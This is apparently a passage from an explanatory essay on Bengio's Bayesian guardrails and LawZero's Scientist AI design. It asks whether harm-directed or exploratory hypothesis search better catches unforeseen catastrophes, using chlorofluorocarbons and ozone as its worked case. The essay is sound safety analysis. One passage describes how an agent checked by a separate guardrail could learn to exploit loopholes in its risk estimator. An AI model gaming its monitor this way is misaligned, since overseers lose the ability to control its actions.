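# Harm-directed search and broad exploration as ways to find unanticipated kinds of catastrophe

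## How a guardrail searches for dangerous hypotheses

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that blocks an AI system's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that developers train on examples of bad outputs to recognise similar ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed a guardrail that would instead consider many possible accounts of how the world works, keep those that fit the evidence, and search those for one in which the proposed action causes harm. If it found a credible one, it would block the action, even though nobody knows whether the account is true.

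Such a check could in principle stop a disaster with no past examples, but whether it does depends on which hypotheses the search finds, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Each of these accounts is a hypothesis (some of the papers write "theory"): a possible description of how the world works, definite enough to predict what an action would lead to. Before anyone looks at data, each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is usually higher for simpler descriptions. The data then count for or against it. A hypothesis on which some chemical is harmless loses ground with every poisoned rat. What comes out is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data have had their effect, and Bayes' rule gives it as

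P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h),

where h is the hypothesis, D is the data, and the sign in the middle means "is proportional to". The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that in fact arrived.

### The most worried member of the committee

Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it will meet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) therefore proposes checking each action at the moment of decision. The paper explains the idea with an imagined committee of wise people, each of whom holds a theory about the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states the probability that it will cause harm.

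The committee could average these figures, which works as long as the correct member sides with the majority. But suppose nine of ten members put the risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a guardrail that tolerates anything under 10% would let the action through. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the real risk is 60%. Taking the highest figure avoids this problem. Because one member is correct, the real risk cannot be higher than the highest figure, and the committee can rely on that bound without knowing which member is right.

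If a guardrail blocked an action whenever any hypothesis predicted catastrophe, it would forbid everything, because someone can always invent a hypothesis in which the action kills everyone. The guardrail therefore has to take into account how credible each hypothesis is, as measured by its posterior probability. One version looks for the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Another shortlists the hypotheses whose posterior is high enough and takes the worst prediction among them. Bengio and colleagues prove formal bounds on the true risk for both versions, under conditions that include a prior above zero for the true hypothesis.

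They also tested the guardrails on a toy problem, a gambling machine with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. An arm's average payout depends on which features count. The agent has to work this out from the payouts, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. The machine explodes and ends the game if a payout exceeds a certain level, so the high payouts the agent seeks are close to the ones that destroy it. With a long shortlist, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a very short one, it rejected hardly any actions and the agent died often. With a shortlist of intermediate length, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

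That is a modest result for the cautious rule, and the experiment did not test what matters most for unforeseen catastrophes, which is the difficulty of finding dangerous hypotheses that might be missing from the set. With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can keep a probability for every one, so the hypothesis that predicts the most harm is always included.

### Two tasks

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from 2024, divides the work of such a guardrail into two tasks. One is to characterise the plausible hypotheses, which means estimating the posterior. The other begins when somebody proposes an action a in a context c: look for a hypothesis h such that

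P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The quantity on the left is the probability that h is true and that the action causes harm. It equals the plausibility of h multiplied by the probability of harm if h is true. The product is therefore small for a far-fetched hypothesis, even if it predicts catastrophe, and for a well-supported hypothesis under which the action is almost certainly harmless. If the search finds a hypothesis that clears the threshold, the guardrail rejects the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead, with a degree of confidence that depends on the threshold and on how good the approximation was.

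Bengio compares the search to what happens when a person about to act thinks of a plausible way the action could go terribly wrong, and then hesitates or picks a safer option. A guardrail would have to come up with such possibilities on demand. A mathematical proof that no hypothesis clears the threshold would be best, an approach Bengio credits to his collaborator David Dalrymple. Without a proof, the guardrail needs heuristics so good at finding dangerous hypotheses that a failure to find one is reassuring.

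Whatever the method, the search for harm draws on the estimated posterior, so it misses any hypothesis that the estimate has overlooked. Bengio points out that the same network would also be used to choose actions. An agent built this way could propose a dangerous action because it lacks the relevant hypothesis, and its guardrail could approve the action for the same reason.

### Sampling hypotheses

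The gambling machine had ten unknown yes-or-no features. A hundred such features would give about 10³⁰ hypotheses, too many for any computer to go through, and would still describe the world very poorly. Bengio's post treats hypotheses as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for each additional bit of description. He does this so that the space will include the correct explanation, or at least the best one that people could conceive. The space is therefore infinite. Data rule out most of the hypotheses, but finding out which ones remain would require checking them.

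So the guardrail has to sample. It generates a limited number of hypotheses, ideally in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and works with those. A traditional sampling method, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the space of hypotheses in small random steps and has to repeat the search when the question changes. An amortized sampler is a neural network that does most of the computing in advance. Training it takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it can quickly generate a hypothesis for a new context. Bengio favours amortized sampling because a network can exploit regularities, so what it learns from some hypotheses carries over to the enormous number it never encounters in training. He adds that a larger network and longer training can improve its approximation of the posterior without any new data about the world.

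One way to train such a sampler is a generative flow network, which samples objects in proportion to a reward. It builds each object piece by piece, for instance a graph of causes and effects one arrow at a time, and at every step the network gives probabilities for the next piece. The designer supplies the reward, a score of zero or more for each finished object. It helps to picture water running from the empty object through all the half-built ones. Training adjusts the streams until as much water leaves each half-built object as enters it, and until the amount that arrives at each finished object equals that object's reward. A sampler that follows the water then produces a finished object x with probability

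P(x) = R(x) / Z,

where R(x) is the reward of x and Z is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects. An object with twice the reward turns up twice as often. An ordinary optimiser, by contrast, would go for the single best scorer.

In Bayes' rule, the product of prior and likelihood is comparatively easy to compute for any one hypothesis. Turning that product into a proper probability requires dividing it by the sum of the products over all hypotheses, which is hard to compute. If the designer uses the product as the reward, a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior without anyone computing the sum. If the designer also multiplies the reward by the probability of harm under each hypothesis, the network favours hypotheses that are both plausible and dangerous.

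All this assumes perfect training. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues used generative flow networks to sample causal structures. Bengio and colleagues cite that line of work as a sign that amortized inference could make the guardrail practical, but Bengio describes what he and his collaborators had shown with causal graphs as "on a small scale".

Imperfect training matters most when it makes the sampler miss a mode, which in Bengio's usage is a hypothesis with high true posterior probability. A network that learns from its own samples gets corrections only for the hypotheses it generates. If training leaves a good hypothesis with almost no probability, the network stops generating it, so its probability stays low and drawing more samples doesn't reveal that it is missing.

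Bengio ranks a missing mode (a plausible hypothesis that the trained sampler almost never produces) as worse than the other errors a sampler can make, because it can make the system confidently wrong about safety. If the network instead treats a bad hypothesis as plausible, the guardrail becomes overly cautious, and a check against the data can often expose the mistake. If the probabilities are slightly off, further training helps, and the designer can leave a margin for error. A missing mode is also only one of several ways to miss a catastrophe.

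### The Scientist AI design of 2026

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build what he calls the Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The version of July 14, 2026 keeps the Bayesian core but changes how hypotheses enter the calculation.

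The basic unit is now a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A step called contextualization prepares the training data by separating facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records that somebody claimed something. A flat-earth website thus enters the data as evidence that someone made a claim about the earth, without the claim being marked true or false. A neural network called the Predictor is trained on this data. Given a context and a statement, it estimates the statement's posterior probability. Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, which is what "disinterested" means in the title.

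The Predictor can answer directly, which is fast but may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. It can also work with the Explainer, a trained generator that proposes latent statements, which would help explain the matter in question but whose truth nobody has observed. For a mathematical conjecture, a latent statement might be the sketch of a proof. The Predictor, not the Explainer, then judges how probable each proposed statement is, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. When the matter to be explained is somebody's claim, the Explainer's proposals must include the possibility that the claim is true.

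The Explainer is an amortized sampler that produces hypotheses in fragments. It works this way because a complete theory of the evidence is too large to compute with, which Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem in 2024. They suggested using partial explanations instead, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

The designers specify a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability twice, once assuming the system releases a given answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. The guardrail then compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from one in a million to two in a million, so for rare events the comparison measures relative increases in risk. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the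 system returns "no prediction" instead of the answer. The same test can apply to the actions of another AI system, if there is a safe default to fall back on.

The guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of harm, which is an average over the posterior. Unlike the committee, it does not single out the credible hypothesis that predicts the most harm. In the example of the ten members, it would use the average of 6.9% rather than the highest estimate of 60%. A low threshold can partly compensate for this, and Bengio and colleagues say the threshold should be conservative. But an average over sampled explanations can reflect a danger only if the Explainer produces an explanation that includes it or the Predictor's fast estimates already allow for it. The Explainer's definition requires statements to be relevant to the query, but not to point to harm or differ from those already proposed.

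Most of this exists only as a specification. The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. It describes the training objective by a required property, that the exact posterior is its only minimum, and assumes that training converges toward that posterior. Its theorems hold under stated assumptions, which it supports with informal arguments. It leaves testing those assumptions and finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior to future work. It also leaves open whether the exact posterior, given the available data, would identify the relevant hazards.

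The systems people have built so far are much smaller, such as the guardrails for the gambling machine and the samplers for small causal graphs. LawZero says it is building the Scientist AI, and its research page lists papers but no released system. Patriquin (2026), a journalist who visited in July, reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to existing models, and that the staff had not decided what the eventual product would be. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. According to the technology news site BetaKit, the Canadian and German governments are giving LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars for researchers, computing power and other expenses.

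More computing power lets a guardrail generate and check more hypotheses before a decision, but this search budget is always finite, while the space of hypotheses is not. Bengio mentions two ways to use the budget and does not say how to divide it between them. In harm-directed search, the guardrail samples hypotheses on the condition that they predict harm from the proposed action, which concentrates the search on dangers that fit a stated definition of harm. The guardrail can also sample from a more exploratory generator, which searches where the current network has not yet been, in case a plausible hypothesis was missed there. When the generator prefers hypotheses unlike those it has already found, this is diversity-seeking exploration, and many of the hypotheses it produces will have nothing to do with harm. Each hypothesis generated one way leaves less of the budget for the other, so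 the choice is whether to direct a limited search toward stated harms or toward unfamiliar hypotheses, when nobody has a complete list of the kinds of catastrophe.

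## Three ways to miss a catastrophe

The two kinds of search are easier to compare using a case where people eventually learned what a search should have found, such as refrigeration. In the 1920s, household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of which could poison a family if a pipe leaked, and manufacturers wanted a safer gas. Suppose a guardrail of the kind Bengio proposes had existed in 1930, and a company had asked it to approve a new refrigerant for worldwide sale.

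The guardrail has five hypotheses about what the gas will do. A harm predicate is a test that decides or scores whether a predicted outcome counts as harm. Here it gives each hypothesis a score between 0 and 1, which the guardrail uses as the probability of harm if that hypothesis is true. The table shows a narrow predicate, which tests whether the gas poisons or burns people, and a broad one, which tests whether many people die from any cause. All the numbers are illustrative.

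| Hypothesis | Posterior | Narrow predicate: "poisons or burns people" | Broad predicate: "many human deaths by any route" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gas is harmless | 0.940 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2. It poisons people | 0.040 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3. It catches fire | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4. It destroys the atmospheric layer that blocks ultraviolet | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| 5. It kills most reef life but no people | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

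The posteriors add up to 1, so the guardrail leaves no probability for hypotheses outside its table. But the table omits a sixth hypothesis because nobody has the concepts to state it.

### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of the plausible catastrophic hypotheses, or of the types of catastrophe, that a search finds. It depends heavily on how we divide catastrophes into types. Suppose a search has found only poisoning and fire, and we judge it by the broad predicate, under which hypotheses 2, 3 and 4 are catastrophic. If the types are causes (poison, fire, ultraviolet), the search has found two of three. If the types are places (near a leaking appliance, across the whole planet), it has found one of two. If the only type is "many people die", coverage is complete. If we split fire into kitchen fires, warehouse fires and fires on ships, coverage by cause rises to four of five,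 although the search has found nothing new.

Weighting by probability gives yet another answer. The three catastrophic hypotheses have a combined probability of 0.059, and poisoning and fire account for 0.055 of that, or 93%. Anyone who thinks the death of the reefs is a catastrophe has to add hypothesis 5 to the count, but hypothesis 6 is excluded either way.

A guardrail needs coverage because people remove the dangers they know about and then go ahead. A single credible hypothesis of harm is enough to block an action, but only until somebody deals with that hypothesis. The company can test the gas on animals and hold a flame to it. If the results are good, hypotheses 2 and 3 lose nearly all their probability, and the guardrail will no longer block the gas unless it has also found hypothesis 4.

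### Unsampled, unrecognised, inexpressible

A catastrophe that escapes the guardrail is unsampled if the generator never produces the hypothesis that predicts it, although the language in which the guardrail writes its hypotheses could state that hypothesis. It is unrecognised if the generator produces the hypothesis but the predicate fails to flag the outcome as harm. It is inexpressible if the guardrail's language cannot state the hypothesis at all. These are working labels used here, and neither Bengio nor the philosophers discussed below divide the matter this way.

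These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Drawing more samples or changing the generator may produce an unsampled hypothesis, but it won't help with an unrecognised one, which needs a wider predicate or a person who reads through the hypotheses and notices what the predicate missed. An inexpressible hypothesis needs new concepts. The labels can also overlap. A search that favours hypotheses that the narrow predicate scores as harmful will hardly ever generate hypothesis 4, which then goes unsampled because the predicate doesn't recognise it.

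The gas is a real one, dichlorodifluoromethane, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that doesn't burn and is barely toxic. The American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, chose it in 1928. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley filled his lungs with it and breathed out over a candle, which went out. This demonstration addressed both hazards covered by the narrow predicate, toxicity and flammability. The gas and its relatives, the chlorofluorocarbons, went into refrigerators, air conditioners and later spray cans.

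These gases looked safe because they react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that, for the same reason, nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere. They drift up for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the harmful ultraviolet, then loses it and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third in roughly a decade, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. The mass deaths of hypothesis 4 did not happen, largely because people found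 the hypothesis in time.

The kind of miss depends on the predicate. With the narrow predicate, the catastrophe was unrecognised. Even if a guardrail had generated hypothesis 4 in 1930, it would have scored it at 0.001. With the broad predicate the score is 0.8, so the generator was at fault, provided that chemists of the day could have stated the hypothesis. They could have stated it roughly, as "the gas destroys the layer that blocks ultraviolet". Physicists had known of the ozone layer since before the First World War, in 1930 Sydney Chapman published an account of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, and chemists had already studied in the laboratory how chlorine breaks ozone down. If the rough statement is enough, the catastrophe was unsampled.

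The answer changes again if a hypothesis has to include the mechanism. The hole over Antarctica depends on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere, which Molina and Rowland did not foresee either. In a language that required that much detail, arguably no one could have expressed the hole in 1930. And if surface reactions count as a separate cause, even the 1974 search found one type of ozone loss and missed another.

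A similar ambiguity appears in *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. They say that early industrialists failed to consider a global greenhouse effect because it lay far beyond their scientific understanding, but also that scientists discovered the possibility in the nineteenth century, though it became widely known only in the 1970s. Both claims can be true, since a few specialists had a concept that most decision-makers lacked. Steele and Stefánsson's term "limited awareness" covers every possibility that a person could not bring to bear on a decision without more evidence or reflection, whether from a lack of concepts or from absent-mindedness, and they think the line between the two is far from sharp. The term therefore covers both unsampled and inexpressible possibilities, which suits a study of human decisions. A guardrail's designers have more reason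 to separate the two kinds, because they can look up what can be expressed in its language.

### Errors in the sampler

Bengio calls the three sampler errors missing modes, spurious modes and inaccurate probabilities. In the refrigerant example, the network would have a missing mode if it gave hypothesis 4 a probability of one in a billion when the true probability is 0.004. It would have a spurious mode if it gave a probability of 0.05 to the gas making people sterile when nothing in the data supports that. It would have an inaccurate probability if it gave poisoning 0.03 instead of the correct 0.04.

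A spurious mode makes the guardrail overly cautious, as Bengio expects, only if the mode predicts harm. A spurious mode that predicts safety takes probability away from all the other modes. If the network gave such a mode half the total probability, the posterior probability of poisoning would fall from 0.040 to 0.020, and a guardrail with a threshold between those values would approve what it should block.

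All three are errors in estimating the posterior, so a perfectly trained sampler would make none of them. It could still approve the refrigerant because it used the narrow predicate or because its language could not express the danger. Bengio's scheme therefore covers the unsampled catastrophes but not the other two kinds.

To avoid missing modes, he proposes having the network read what people have written, translating human theories into the language of its hypotheses, and making sure that it considers every one. The system would discard theories that conflict with the data. It could then lack a plausible theory only if humans lack it too, and it would predict harm whenever a person would have predicted it from a plausible published theory.

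Sometimes that would be very useful. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes French doctors in Panama who, during the first attempt to build the canal, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. According to the paper, the doctors had no idea that they were spreading the disease. But the Cuban physician Carlos Finlay had proposed in 1881 that mosquitoes transmit it, and a guardrail with access to Finlay's work would have had the hypothesis available.

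The refrigerant is a harder case. By 1930 much of the chemistry behind hypothesis 4 was in print, but in separate literatures, and no one had combined it. Bengio's space of hypotheses contains whatever a human could build from existing pieces. But making a network consider every piece is much easier than making it consider every combination, because 10,000 pieces form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Even if the system would miss only what humans also miss, that might offer little protection here, because humans missed this danger for more than forty years.

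Bengio's prior makes this problem worse because it favours short descriptions. He notes that a published theory has a very short one, since a bibliographic reference is enough to identify it. A reference to one of a hundred million papers takes about 27 bits, so a new idea that takes 60 bits to describe starts with a prior more than eight billion times lower. Data usually make up for this difference, but before the gas is on the market the data are the same under hypotheses 1 and 4, so nothing offsets the published idea's advantage. Guinea pigs and candles behave the same whether or not the gas will one day reach the stratosphere. The prior also blurs the distinction between hypotheses that are not sampled and hypotheses that cannot be expressed. In a language of arbitrary computer programs hardly anything is strictly inexpressible, but a hypothesis that needs new concepts has a very long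 description and almost no chance of being sampled.

In Bengio's design, one network both chooses actions and checks them, so a mode missing from the guardrail is also missing from the agent. Accidents like Midgley's are still possible, but the agent cannot deliberately exploit a mechanism it does not represent. This is strictly true only if both uses rely on a single estimate of the posterior. A trained network approximates the answer to each kind of query separately, so it might use a hypothesis when searching for ways to reach a goal but fail to generate it when searching for harm.

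The claim fails when the agent is a separate system. The 2026 design allows the guardrail to check the actions of other AI systems, which may have learned from different data and have hypotheses that the guardrail lacks. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The agent could learn to do this without understanding the loopholes, because if proposals are rewarded for passing the check, training will favour those that fall where the guardrail has no hypotheses.

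The formal bounds have a similar weak point. In the shortlist version, a hypothesis stays on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis h\* remains on the list at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × P(h\*),

where P(h\*) is its prior. With a 5% tolerance for failure and a prior of 0.004, α has to be below 0.0002. With a prior of one in a billion it has to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which could make the list enormous, and with a prior of zero no value of α will do. For independent observations, the paper notes, a missing truth leads the posterior to settle on whichever available theories come closest to it. But "closest" refers to how well they predict the data. A theory can match the truth on every guinea pig and be wrong about the stratosphere.

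### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before anyone tried to build guardrails. In geometry, if two theorems contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether two hypotheses in physics ever exhaust the possibilities in this way. Light might consist of particles or waves, but it might also be something nobody had yet imagined.

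Kyle Stanford made a historical argument for this worry in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). As Votsis summarizes it in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. Stanford expects the same is true of scientists today. He criticizes eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Such an inference is reliable only if the list of competitors included all the plausible ones. Concluding that something is safe because a search found no credible hypothesis of harm is an inference of this kind.

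Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that later theories tend to keep the parts of earlier ones that made them work, so we can trust those parts. This reply has some force as a defence of science, but it helps less with unforeseen hazards, because the parts that survive are mostly the ones that experiments had tested, and a side effect nobody has looked for lies outside them. Stanford's argument is also about fundamental theories, whereas alternatives can go unconceived for ordinary reasons, and understanding the refrigerant's harm required no revolution in physics or chemistry.

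Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of what goes wrong when one can't reason about hypotheses that are not on the list. A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish is infected with probability 1% if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. If she began with even odds, she should now be about 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case all five tests were certain to be positive. If that hypothesis had been on her list from the start, with a prior probability of one third, its probability would now be about 99.97%. Because it wasn't, the standard Bayesian scheme gives it a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

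The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested it in 1970 and advised against giving it a numerical probability. Another philosopher, John Earman, later described how a new theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all and takes some of its probability. He was unhappy with this, partly because less probability would be left for each new theory than for the one before.

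Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, open-minded Bayesianism, gives the catch-all an unspecified probability τ and scales the listed hypotheses by 1 − τ. The unknown quantities cancel in ratios between listed hypotheses, so the inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one, but she can no longer say how probable either is. A new hypothesis takes part of τ and leaves the old ratios unchanged. Because τ has no fixed value, adding hypotheses does not visibly deplete Earman's reserve.

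For the refrigerant, the listed hypotheses give an average probability of harm of about 5.4% under the broad predicate. With a catch-all this becomes

(1 − τ) × 0.054 + τ × x,

where x is the unknown probability of harm if none of the five is true. Suppose that somebody ignores Shimony's advice and sets τ at 0.05. As x may be anything from 0 to 1, the risk then lies somewhere between 5.1% and 10.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% could not tell whether to approve. The catch-all makes the guardrail's ignorance visible, but it contains no hypothesis that anyone could test.

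Open-mindedness can also undermine a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian learning, that predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis when it is among those under consideration. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee because someone may keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data so far, each of which looks excellent when it is added. Their repair prevents this by not letting old evidence count in favour of a new hypothesis. But it would also stop the inspector from counting her five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips, even though it was reasonable for her to do so. A guardrail that generates hypotheses after seeing the data must likewise either count that data in their favour, and risk accepting false hypotheses made to fit it, or ignore evidence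 that may reasonably support them.

### Growing awareness

The catch-all provides a place for new hypotheses but leaves open what should happen to the old probabilities when one arrives. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as an assignment of one consequence to every available act. Two acts and two possible consequences make four states, and adding a third consequence makes nine. Awareness can grow through a new consequence (syphilis, for Europeans after Columbus), a new act (the nuclear chain reaction), or a new link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. Yellow fever is their example of a new link. The refrigerant is another, because people already knew about leaking gases and sunburn but not about the link between them.

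Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, recognising new possibilities reduces the probability of every old one by the same proportion. If the sixth hypothesis became expressible in 1930 and received a probability of 0.02, every probability in the table would be multiplied by 0.98, and poisoning would remain 8/3 times as probable as fire.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require this. They distinguish refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones, from expansion, which adds a possibility that the old list left out. For example, someone wondering whether tonight's French film is a thriller or a comedy might refine those possibilities by realising that its French could be easy or hard, or expand them by realising that it could be a drama. Either realisation may change how the old possibilities relate to one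 another, and then there is no reason for the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same.

The refrigerant is a simple example. Suppose chemists who had thought only about the cold gas realise that a flame can break it down into poisons, as happens with chlorofluorocarbons. They now know that a kitchen fire next to a refrigerator could poison people, so hypothesis 2 should become more probable relative to hypothesis 3, although both were already on the list. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani with a two-stage procedure, in which the agent first works out how the set of possibilities has changed and then distributes belief over it. Schipper (2025), in a preliminary note, goes further and lets an agent who had slight doubts about her original prior abandon it when she becomes aware of something new. If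 they are right, a guardrail may have to recompute its whole table when a new hypothesis is added, whereas reverse Bayesianism would only rescale it.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether anyone can take unknown possibilities into account before knowing what they are. They doubt that a person can make sense of "every other way the world might be", because she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to subtract the ones she has thought of. But she can have a vaguer suspicion that a certain kind of surprise is in store, which they call a subjective catch-all. Their example is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every contingency she can name and still decline because of what she suspects about the contingencies she can't name. They think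 this is consistent with maximising expected utility, as long as she assigns the suspicion its own probability and utility.

People learn from experience that some situations, especially those involving new technology, tend to bring such surprises. Without thinking of ozone, a careful reasoner in 1930 could have noticed that the gas was new, that almost nothing broke it down, and that the company meant to sell it everywhere. These facts would have been a reason to look harder, or to start small. But a guardrail that blocked everything new on such grounds would have kept the ammonia and the sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens.

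## What a harm predicate can and cannot recognise

A hypothesis about the refrigerant predicts what will happen if the company sells it. Whether that outcome counts as harm is a separate question, which the guardrail settles with its harm predicate. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. One of their examples computes its probability as

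P(H = 1 | a, h) = Σ P(s | a, h) × P(H = 1 | s),

where a is the action, h is the hypothesis, and the sum runs over every outcome s that might follow. The first factor comes from the hypothesis and the second from the predicate. Suppose hypothesis 4 gives an 80% chance that the ozone layer thins enough to kill many people. The broad predicate scores that outcome at 1, which yields the 0.8 in the table. The narrow predicate scores it near zero, so the product stays near zero however much evidence supports hypothesis 4.

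The paper's bounds hold for any definition of harm with a yes-or-no answer. They require a process that produces information about harm, but the paper leaves building that process to future work. A guardrail could therefore satisfy every bound even if its harm predicate omits something people care about.

### Rules, lists, classifiers and sentences

The simplest predicate is a fixed rule. In the gambling-machine experiment, harm meant a payout above a set level. Anyone can check such a rule, but it covers only what its designer wrote down.

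Guardrails for language models often work from a list of categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a standard list of 12 hazards, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups into seven classes so that each has enough training examples. The paper starts from a public standard so that verdicts from different systems can be compared. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list, with 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. One of the narrower categories covers natural environmental risks, including risks to ecosystems and wildlife, so a predicate built on that list might flag the dying reefs of hypothesis 5, but only because somebody had already thought of the category.

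Adding categories to a single model can also create conflicts between them. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on 32,460 examples from 15 unsafe categories and found that the categories interfere with one another because each needs a different boundary between safe and unsafe. They propose specialised guardrails instead, with new ones that can be added as threats emerge.

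A trained classifier learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples and may recognise cases that nobody listed. How far it generalises depends on the examples, which developers increasingly generate with a language model, one category at a time. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a coarse instruction produces only a few typical examples, so how finely developers divide their categories limits coverage. Bengio advises against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them, learning the examples without the concept.

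He would rather have people describe the kind of harm they care about in ordinary language, through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then assign a probability to every plausible interpretation of the description, using everything people have written as evidence. A description in words is also easy to change. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tests guard models on policies that were not in their training, such as a ban on tax advice, and some of these policies contradict the categories the models learned.

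### Does a directed search find only what it recognises?

The case against harm-directed search assumes that the search prefers hypotheses the predicate scores highly, and that an unanticipated catastrophe scores low because whoever wrote the predicate did not have it in mind. If both assumptions are true, directed search steers away from the catastrophes that people most need it to find.

The first premise is true almost by definition, and the effect can be large. If the guardrail samples from the posterior without direction, it draws hypothesis 4 once in 250 samples. If it samples in proportion to the posterior multiplied by the narrow predicate's score, it draws hypothesis 4 about once in 12,600 samples, one-fiftieth as often. With the broad predicate instead, it draws hypothesis 4 about once in 17 samples, 15 times as often as without direction.

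So the argument depends on the second premise, where "unanticipated" is ambiguous. The premise is false if the catastrophe is a new cause of a known outcome. Nobody in 1930 expected a refrigerant to damage the ozone layer, but a predicate that counts deaths by any route can flag hypothesis 4 without any mention of ozone, because people already knew that mass death was bad. The objection is right if the catastrophe is a new kind of bad outcome, as the death of the reefs would be for a designer who had thought only of people. The broad predicate gives hypothesis 5 a score of 0.001, the same as for a harmless gas, and a search directed by that predicate produces hypothesis 5 once in about 54,000 draws, compared with once in 1,000 without direction.

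One lesson is that predicates should specify outcomes and not causes. "Poisons or burns people" fails on hypothesis 4 only because it specifies how people die. But an outcome predicate can flag only consequences that someone has worked out. "The gas destroys ozone" does not mention a death, and someone must still infer that losing ozone lets in more ultraviolet light, which causes cancers and crop failures. In the 2026 design, the Predictor would have to make those inferences when it estimates the probability of harm, so it would need to know what ozone does. Hypothesis 4 would also have scored low under a predicate that counted only deaths within ten years of the first sale, because the gas takes decades to do its damage.

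Whether a harm counts as a new kind of outcome or only a new cause also depends on how general the predicate is. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. A predicate that counted severe pain in anyone would have covered the babies, but someone would still have had to hypothesise that they felt it. Some harms that look new therefore involve new facts about something people already valued. General wording helps with those harms but leaves more to interpretation, because somebody still has to decide who counts as "anyone".

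### How classifiers handle unfamiliar harms

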